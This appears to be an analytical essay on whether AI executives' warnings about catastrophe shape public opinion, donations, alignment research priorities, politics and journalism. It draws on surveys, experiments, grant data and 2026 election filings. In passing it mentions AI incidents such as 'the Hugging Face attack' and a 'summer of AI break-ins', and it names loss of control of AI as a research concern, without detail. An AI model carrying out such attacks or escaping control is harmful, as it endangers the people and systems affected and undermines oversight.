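Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the speaker, and the Harvard audience heard a campaigner rather than a company. The closest evidence on company speakers is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

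In late July 2026, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' worries with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and risks that earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them.

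The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. If the result holds up, AI incidents persuade some people more than executives do. But the two influences are hard to separate completely, since the public knows about some incidents only because a company disclosed them.

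Engagious also found that participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This weakens the regulatory capture argument, because executives who wanted such rules would not need to frighten anybody to win public support.

### Measuring gifts instead of opinions

Research on other causes shows how much an opinion survey can miss. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and try to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects from child poverty to nuclear war. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants could then sign with their name and email address, and in the first of two experiments they could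 give part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They raised the average donation by 8p. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few versions, by a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment found no clear correlation either. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds there, but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign.

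Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while most signatures came from people who did. If AI warnings work the same way, a warning could raise donations from people who were already worried without changing poll results. It could also frighten thousands of people new to the issue without leading any of them to donate. The experiments on AI risk measured newcomers' opinions far better than they measured donations from existing supporters.

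Experiments can test how the speaker affects actual donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants received a £1 bonus and talked about a charity with either an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to the AI donated 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus. None of this research included an AI safety group, so it cannot show how much such a group would raise.

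### An experiment that would test the critics' claim

The extinction statement of May 2023 would make a good test, because the heads of three AI companies and independent academics all signed the same sentence. Researchers could show that sentence to every participant and vary which signatory they name beside it, without deceiving anyone.

| Group | What it reads |
|---|---|
| A | A neutral article about AI |
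| B | The statement, with Dario Amodei named as a signatory |
| C | The statement, with Yoshua Bengio named |
| D | The statement, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety named |
| E | A factual account of the Hugging Face attack, with no warning from anyone |

Everyone would then receive £1 to keep or to divide between an alignment nonprofit, a group that works on AI's present harms and a malaria charity. If group B gave more to the alignment nonprofit than group A, the company's warning would have raised money. If B also gave it more than C and D did, the company's name would have raised more than a professor's or a campaigner's. Group E would show how much people give in response to events alone. The experiment would also test the distraction claim more fairly, since money given to one charity cannot go to another.

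The experiment would be affordable. Suppose gifts have a standard deviation of 40p. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5p between two groups, researchers would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40² / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

people in each group, or 5,000 altogether. Hackenburg and colleagues had 8,000 in their first experiment alone. A second round of questions a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

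However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from giving away a fortune. An adviser to rich donors could run a more realistic test by sending half of its clients a briefing that opens with Amodei's warning and the other half one that opens with Bengio's. But large gifts vary so much that the result would probably be useless. With 100 clients in each half and a standard deviation of $1 million in the size of gifts, the adviser could reliably detect a difference in the average gift only if it were about $400,000 or more. Most of the field's money also comes from two funders, which is too few to randomise.

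## Surveys, interviews and publication counts: what alignment researchers believe and work on

The last step in the critics' argument is that donations and attention steer what the alignment community works on. Company warnings might also influence researchers directly by changing how dangerous they think AI is. Researchers' beliefs are fairly easy to study with questionnaires. Finding out how they divide their working time is harder, and finding out why they divide it that way is harder still.

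### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, whose surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 covered people who publish at top AI venues. In the 2024 results, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Alexander adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

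AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 people answered in 2023, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high probabilities.

Worry may hardly have changed, even though it appears to have doubled in a year. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey included four versions of the question, one of which already had a median of 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to an earlier AI Impacts survey gave more than 10%. Unlike a count of "at least 10%", that figure leaves out everyone who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number.

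The longer record is more useful for judging the critics' claim. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. If executives' warnings had persuaded large numbers of AI researchers, the median should have risen. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts surveyed 352 people the first time and 2,778 the second. AI products may change researchers' minds more than warnings do. *Why do Experts Disagree* cites evidence that the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how people saw progress towards human-level AI.

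Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question. AI Impacts replies that every respondent who finished the survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the answers were similar.

Low response rates are a more serious problem. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader pointed out that only 15% of the people invited had responded, and suspected that unworried researchers had ignored the invitation. Suppose half of those who responded gave at least 5%, but only a quarter of the others would have. The share among everyone invited would then be

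0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 29%

Concluding that hardly anyone in the field worries about extinction would require assuming a much bigger difference between the two groups.

### What worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London asked an open question instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 researchers whose responses they analysed, 3,718 answered this question. The team sorted the answers by hand and found that only 3.4% were about existential risk. They call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

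It is a weaker correction than it looks, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is certain to happen. The team also split closely related worries across several categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (the largest category) | 10.6% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
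| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last five categories add up to 12.0%, more than malicious use. The true combined share is probably lower, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories, and some answers under "advanced AI" express curiosity more than fear. Even so, the 3% figure alone is too low an estimate of how many researchers worry about losing control of AI.

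This survey also had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis includes 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or about 4.3%. If non-response is a reason to dismiss the AI Impacts figures, it is also a reason to dismiss the 3%.

The two results are compatible. In the London survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, so most AI researchers seem to like the technology, and many of them also think it has a small chance of ending in disaster. Most of these researchers do not work on alignment, but the alignment community tries to recruit them. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

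### Company staff and academics

The 2024 survey shows that academics worry, but it does not establish Alexander's claim that they worry as much as company staff, because he gives no separate figure for the staff.

In the London survey, respondents who worked at firms were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Hardly any named the environment. This is some evidence that industry is not the source of the alarm, but it is weak because "firms" covers every kind of business, and very few businesses build frontier models.

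Interviews with people who build AI systems give a different impression. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. All the company researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. The academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

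The interviewees offered several reasons for this divide.

- Company researchers had watched AI overcome one predicted limit after another.
- People who already believed in rapid progress had left universities to join the companies.
- Companies need investors, which rewards big promises, whereas academics need to satisfy reviewers, who reward criticism.
- Academics risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they raised the subject.

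One researcher at a company said its leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. Company leaders may therefore influence researchers' attention a good deal through what they say at work, even without public warnings.

The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The study came out of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that Open Philanthropy lists among its grantees in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. A study from that programme is likely to reach people who take the subject seriously, so 20 out of 25 is not a reliable estimate of the share among all AI researchers.

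By 2026 many company employees were willing to express concern publicly. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The petition came two months before Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But the petition doesn't record how many employees declined to sign, and junior staff might have felt pressure to sign because some signatories were senior.

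Concern extends beyond the companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey came after a summer of AI break-ins and an autumn of warnings, so its timing doesn't let us separate their effects.

### How the field forms its views

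Surveys record what researchers believe at one moment. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how those beliefs spread and last. It describes people who worry about AI catastrophe as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and studies four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

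The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. In this story, the new employee brings the community's ideas into the company, and a chief executive's public warning plays no part.

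Ahmed and colleagues say that Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened and expanded the AI safety community in 2022 and widened its influence on how outsiders think about AI. This supports one part of the critics' argument, that donors shape the field. But the study did not look as closely at the rival community of researchers who work on AI's present harms. Any young field may rely on forums, career advice and prizes to hold it together, so without that comparison the study cannot show that AI safety researchers depend on them unusually heavily.

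The people the paper studies raised few objections on LessWrong, where somebody posted its abstract and introduction. The comments were about the formatting, and one reader could not find the main point. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is friendly to the field, is a more substantial response. It acknowledges that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

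Ahmed has since made the broader claim that familiar stories about AI, including that it threatens humanity's existence, help determine how governments fund research and how journalists present the technology (UCLA DataX, *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*). The editors of the journal issue that carried her paper went further, arguing that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appeared to limit what computer scientists could say in mainstream publications (reported in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

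Field's interviews suggest that academics also feel pressure in the other direction. One company researcher thought that academics avoided talking about self-improving AI partly because they feared losing funding. If that is common, concerns about funding have discouraged academics from discussing the subject that critics accuse industry of promoting. But one person's impression of other people's reasons is weak evidence. The editors' claim about industrialists would also need its own evidence, such as papers that journals rejected or authors withdrew.

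### Counting people and papers

Estimates of the field's size are rough. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation, puts it at about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, of which 600 were technical. More company employees than that signed *Pacing the Frontier* a year later, so either many signatories work on something other than safety or the estimate misses a lot of company staff. Both are plausible. The total also doesn't show how many of the 1,100 work for AI companies, which would be the most useful figure for judging the companies' influence.

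Donors pay for people to enter the field. MATS trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, and Open Philanthropy says that graduates of MATS and similar programmes have contributed to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), evaluations and work on loss of control. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that one career change costs between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on the programme, so $1 million would pay for between 25 and 200 career changes. The money has less effect if some trainees would have entered the field anyway, as applicants to such programmes often might.

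Counting papers would show more directly what researchers work on, but the result depends on which papers count as safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include a paper on biased hiring software. They argue that this view conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Companies' share of safety papers could be very different under this broad definition than under one that includes only work on controlling advanced AI.

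Publication counts based on academic journals also miss work that appears only on forums and any results that companies keep secret. Citations are even harder to interpret. A university researcher may cite a company's paper because it influenced what they chose to study, or only because it describes the model they tested.

To find people to survey, O'Donovan and colleagues gathered 43,325 AI articles that 165,226 authors had posted between January 2020 and February 2024. A better count could sort these articles by topic, date and each author's employer to show whether safety topics appeared first at companies or elsewhere, at least in public papers.

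### What the grants pay for

Grants show donors' priorities more clearly. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post, sorted Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety by subject. The author found $28 million in grants for 2024, which was not yet over, and assigned 68% of the money to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. The rest went to interpretability, robustness and other subjects. Open Philanthropy gave Algorithmic Research Group $1,052,500 to develop such tests for language models.

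The author spent only a few hours on the analysis, judged most grants by their names, and warned that there were errors. In the comments, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker confirmed that many of the year's grants came from a single call for proposals on evaluations, which helps explain the high figure. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training of researchers through a separate programme, which the author had not counted. Including it would lower the 68%.

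The rest of the funding fell, which critics would not predict. Excluding evaluations, technical safety grants dropped 30%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, the year company leaders signed the extinction statement. The author projected $10.8 million for 2024, which would be a drop of about 83% over two years. At least in the short run, then, the warnings did not lead the field's main funder to spend more on alignment research. The publicity may have had a delayed effect, since Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient, gave far more in 2025.

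The 68% figure is also out of date. Coefficient's later grants to Resolution and Redwood Research are each far larger than the whole $28 million, and a few grants of that size could completely change how funding is divided between topics. Coefficient's total for 2025 does not separate technical safety from security and field-building.

Some members of the alignment community disliked the emphasis on evaluations. The post's author worried that evaluations would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous AI appears without stopping anyone from building it. One reader thought the emphasis was a mistake because government AI safety institutes already focused on evaluations.

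### Why companies and nonprofits study the same things

Companies, nonprofits and governments all evaluate AI models, and companies and nonprofits both worry about automated AI research. Critics could take this overlap as a sign that companies set the priorities and everybody else adopts them.

Influence sometimes runs from nonprofits to companies instead. METR, a nonprofit, introduced a measure of AI progress based on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. About five months later, researchers at leading companies cited it in Field's interviews as a way to tell how close AI was to doing their jobs.

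The companies have led on automated research by pursuing it. Pachocki described automating scientific discovery as one of OpenAI's main priorities. Nonprofits that study the danger are responding to a product somebody is trying to build, and they would have reason to do so even if OpenAI had never warned about anything. I. J. Good described the basic danger in the 1960s, but it was not an urgent research topic when no company was close to trying to automate research.

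Access to models may explain other choices. According to Transformer, a handful of specialised chips was enough to train a language model less than a decade ago. One of O'Donovan's respondents complained that only rich and big organisations could now afford the computing. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run many kinds of evaluation on it, whereas much interpretability work requires a copy of the model's parameters. Nonprofits might choose evaluations because they are feasible. But companies, which have full access to their own models, also run evaluations, so limited access can explain only why outsiders choose them.

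The simplest explanation is that everyone faces the same technical problems. Companies, governments and nonprofits all need to know what a new model can do before they can decide how dangerous it is, and each can see that without copying the others. This explains the shared interest in evaluations well, but it is less good at explaining why everyone chooses the same approach to a problem when many look equally promising.

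Each explanation predicts something different about who changes topic, and when.

| Explanation | What should come before a shift in topics | Who should shift |
|---|---|---|
| Companies set the fashion | A prominent company paper or statement | Mostly people who want company jobs, money or approval |
| Access makes topics feasible | The release of a model or tool that outsiders can study | Outsiders, and only on topics that need it |
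| The same technical problems | A new capability or an incident | Everyone at about the same time, including people with no company ties |

Releases of models that anyone can download are a good test of whether access mainly determines what outside researchers study. If it does, interpretability research outside the companies should grow after each strong release, while theoretical work that needs no model should not. Companies may soon restrict access, which would allow the opposite test. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. In that case, outsiders' topics should drift away from the companies' if access is the main influence, but could stay close to them if fashion is.

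The evaluation grants suggest that funders, too, can influence what researchers work on. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on evaluations and received them. It also knows which applicants it narrowly rejected, and comparing them with those it narrowly accepted would be close to an experiment. If both groups were still working on evaluations two years later, the money had little effect on their choice of topic. The grants did influence that choice if the rejected applicants had moved on to something else. The internal memos that led to the call for proposals would show whether an AI company's warning contributed to it.

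## Case reports: companies, funders and the press acting directly on the debate

Election filings, court papers and leaked messages sometimes show who tried to influence the debate over AI risk, and how. Like a medical case report, which can establish that a drug caused a rash once but not how often it does so, these records can show that an attempt happened but not how common such attempts are. They also don't show whether the attempt worked. A filing can prove that someone paid a campaign group, but showing that the payment changed anybody's mind takes other evidence. The known cases are also a skewed sample. American law requires super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to name their donors, while an executive's phone call to a rich friend leaves no public record.

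### Political money for and against regulation

The two largest networks of AI super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The figures below come from the writer Molly White's tracker (Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First*). The Public First figures date from October.

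| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money its super PACs raised | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees, $3.15 million together |
| Largest expense | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
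| Affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Two venture capitalists, along with OpenAI's president and his wife, supplied about 93% of Leading the Future's money. On the other side, Amodei gave $1 million on 4 May 2026, and the five employees gave about $2.2 million in June, including $400,000 from Jan Leike.

Public First's super PACs spent about $10 million more than the tracker shows them raising. Most of the difference probably came from Public First Action, which sent the network's Democratic arm nearly $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, half in February and half in July. Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit cannot use this money to influence elections, but a gift that pays for a group's educational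 work frees its other money for campaigns, which weakens the condition.

How much the network depends on Anthropic is hard to establish. Citation Needed calls Anthropic its chief funder. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group claimed in June to have raised over $80 million, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. If the claim is true, three quarters of the money came from others. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, rejected Fortune's (2026) suggestion that it was an Anthropic tool and said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations. Naming those organisations would settle the matter. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* says Anthropic is Public First Action's only publicly known donor.

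Anthropic called its July gift "one way in which we're trying to raise the salience" of the policy debate. This is unusually direct evidence that an AI company has paid to increase attention to AI risk. Anthropic's two gifts together exceed what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025. In the same announcement, Anthropic supported independent evaluation of AI models and a government power to block dangerous ones, both of which would constrain the company. It also supported tighter limits on chip exports and on distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

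### What the money bought

The two networks put over a third of their spending into one race, the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting rules on the largest AI developers. The networks and other pro-safety groups together spent $27 million on the race, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future spent its money to defeat Bores, and he lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he promised on election night not to take his cues from either company.

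Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats over the election cycle. Their biggest general election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost and whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026) concluded in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that both industries' super PACs won every race they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. A group that supports nine certain winners and one loser in a close race can advertise a 90% success rate without having affected any result.

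Some of the advertising had no visible connection with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad told voters in Utah that they could trust a Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned extinction, so AI executives can spend heavily on politics without spreading warnings about AI risk.

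The industry's campaign against regulation may have accidentally helped safety groups raise money. Public First Action's organisers attributed their $80 million to a backlash against super PACs that attacked supporters of regulation. Fundraisers have an obvious incentive to say this, but if they are right, the campaign brought in donations that no company's warning had prompted.

### OpenAI's president and OpenAI's staff

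In their political donations, Anthropic and its chief executive funded one side and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the other, which does not fit the idea that AI companies are pushing a single message. OpenAI itself says it funded neither side. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, said that the company had never donated to a super PAC and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the distraction Leading the Future had caused and had no plans to give more.

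Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how distant OpenAI was from the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI acknowledges that the organisers consulted its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, while setting up the super PAC, but says he is not currently involved. Leading the Future says it has never received money from OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees mostly donated to the side that Anthropic supports. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that two OpenAI workers had given $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC. A third donation, of $200,000, went to another group supporting Bores. Sixteen employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote the 2024 California safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Zhao Li, who studies corporate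 political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that such workers are free to disagree with their bosses because they are hard to replace.

These donations total $584,000, and at most three people gave about 70% of that. Fearn (2026) reported that by mid-July the number of OpenAI employees giving to Guardrails Alliance had grown to seven, but they had given only about $215,000 in total. The filings therefore show that OpenAI's politically active donors favoured regulation, but we can infer little from them about colleagues who gave nothing. Giving was just as concentrated at Google DeepMind, where staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 from one engineer to Public First.

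A critic could reasonably answer that Anthropic and OpenAI want different rules because their businesses would benefit from different ones. But that critic would be giving up the claim that the industry as a whole is trying to frighten the public.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the subpoenas were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

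The best-known case involves Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, recounts that Calvin received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for Encode and one for him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them while Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* includes Calvin's account and treats the subpoenas as an attack on supporters of SB 53, a California AI safety bill that had not yet passed at the time.

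Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected this. According to The Decoder, he told critics that Encode had sided with Musk early on, that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

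Both accounts could be partly true. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had grounds to ask Encode about Musk whether or not OpenAI cared about the bill. It would have had weaker grounds to ask a nonprofit that had stayed out of the lawsuit. A company can also make a lawful request knowing that a small charity will struggle to pay lawyers to answer it.

The episode shows that OpenAI used a lawsuit to look into who was behind its critics. The subpoenas did not keep Calvin quiet, and his post about them went viral. Their effect on other nonprofits is harder to see. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the subpoenas had unsettled nonprofit leaders who were watching the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant from the foundation might tone down its criticism of OpenAI without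 being asked, and there would be no record of what it chose not to publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also influence researchers by giving them inside access. In its October 2026 announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

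Comparing the arrangement to bank examination makes it look better than it is, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot dismiss them. Still, a right to redact a report is much weaker than a right to suppress it, and outsiders without access would have less to publish.

These agreements affect how the alignment community spends its working time. The six people who study Anthropic from the inside have less time to study other things, and an agreed scope gives OpenAI a say in what its assessors examine. The companies can have this influence without frightening the public or giving anyone a grant. Evaluators could make this influence easier to judge by stating in every report how much the company removed, why, and how long it asked them to wait.

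### Who pays for AI journalism

Some of the alignment community's donors fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of early-career journalists who spend several months at outlets such as Bloomberg, *TIME*, NBC News and The Verge. The center had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which names Coefficient as the center's largest donor. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs.

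A Tarbell fellow wrote NBC's story about the subpoenas. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter but did not challenge the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell, was one of the groups in the story, and NBC had not mentioned the connection. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

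Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what its fellows write. The fellows answer to editors at their host outlets, and Tarbell says it never directs assignments or angles. Coefficient says it has no involvement in coverage decisions either.

Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that Tarbell has already exercised its influence by choosing the fellows. A firewall that protects articles doesn't address this objection, because Tarbell picks the reporter before there is an article. Tarbell replies that it selects for journalistic skill and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. But even if the fellows were perfectly fair, they would increase the amount of AI coverage. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, so donors were paying for a reporter on AI while the newsroom was losing other reporters.

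The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found safety and regulation among their most frequent topics. The articles it listed covered deepfakes, cheating, bigoted output from models, the energy that data centres use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders. Many of these are the present harms that talk of extinction supposedly crowds out, yet people who fear extinction were helping to pay for the coverage. The review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so it cannot show that their choice of topics was unusual.

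Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, raises a harsher objection. It makes much the same accusation as Bass, tying Tarbell's funding to Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. If the accusation is right, we would expect the fellows to go easy on Anthropic. But Tani, who thinks editors should be more wary of such arrangements, noted that fellows had published work critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

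AI companies also fund journalism. OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news in July 2026, and Axios disclosed in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that OpenAI was helping to pay for Axios' expansion into several cities. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme with journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. Axios says it has editorial independence, the same assurance that Tarbell gives. Until somebody compares what their reporters wrote, anyone who dismisses one assurance should be equally doubtful about the other.

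### A funder's conditions on speech

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began to penalise some kinds of public speech in 2026. According to Manifund, the company that runs the fund's grant rounds says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. On 3 October the fund withdrew its support for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, three days after announcing it, calling his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

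The fund also invited nine outside organisations to advise on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company says that the panel could not approve or veto grants, and that its own earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as having that power. Only four members have been publicly identified: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

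There is some reason to suspect that AI companies influenced these decisions. Both of the fund's donors, Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. Five of the panel's members are anonymous, and in March two of the four named members had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. A ban on inflammatory speech would also suit a company with protesters outside its offices.

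The funders' own judgement is the more likely explanation, since Tallinn also pays for campaigns to restrict AI. Donors who want such restrictions have a reason to avoid extremists, because one violent or abusive grantee could discredit all their other grantees. The panel raises a more ordinary conflict of interest, since nonprofits that rely on donations were advising on grants to other organisations in their field.

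One withdrawn grant can't show whether companies are influencing the fund or its donors mainly care about tone, but the fund's later decisions could provide better evidence. If companies are influencing it, we would expect the fund to turn away groups that politely demand binding limits on AI and to tolerate abuse aimed at the companies' critics. If the donors mainly care about tone, we would expect it to reject abusive applicants whatever policy they favour.

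The new rule complicates the fundraising argument, because applicants to one of the field's largest funders can now lose a grant for making an inflammatory statement. Applicants who soberly warn that AI could kill everyone are presumably still eligible, since most of the fund's grants are meant to reduce that risk.
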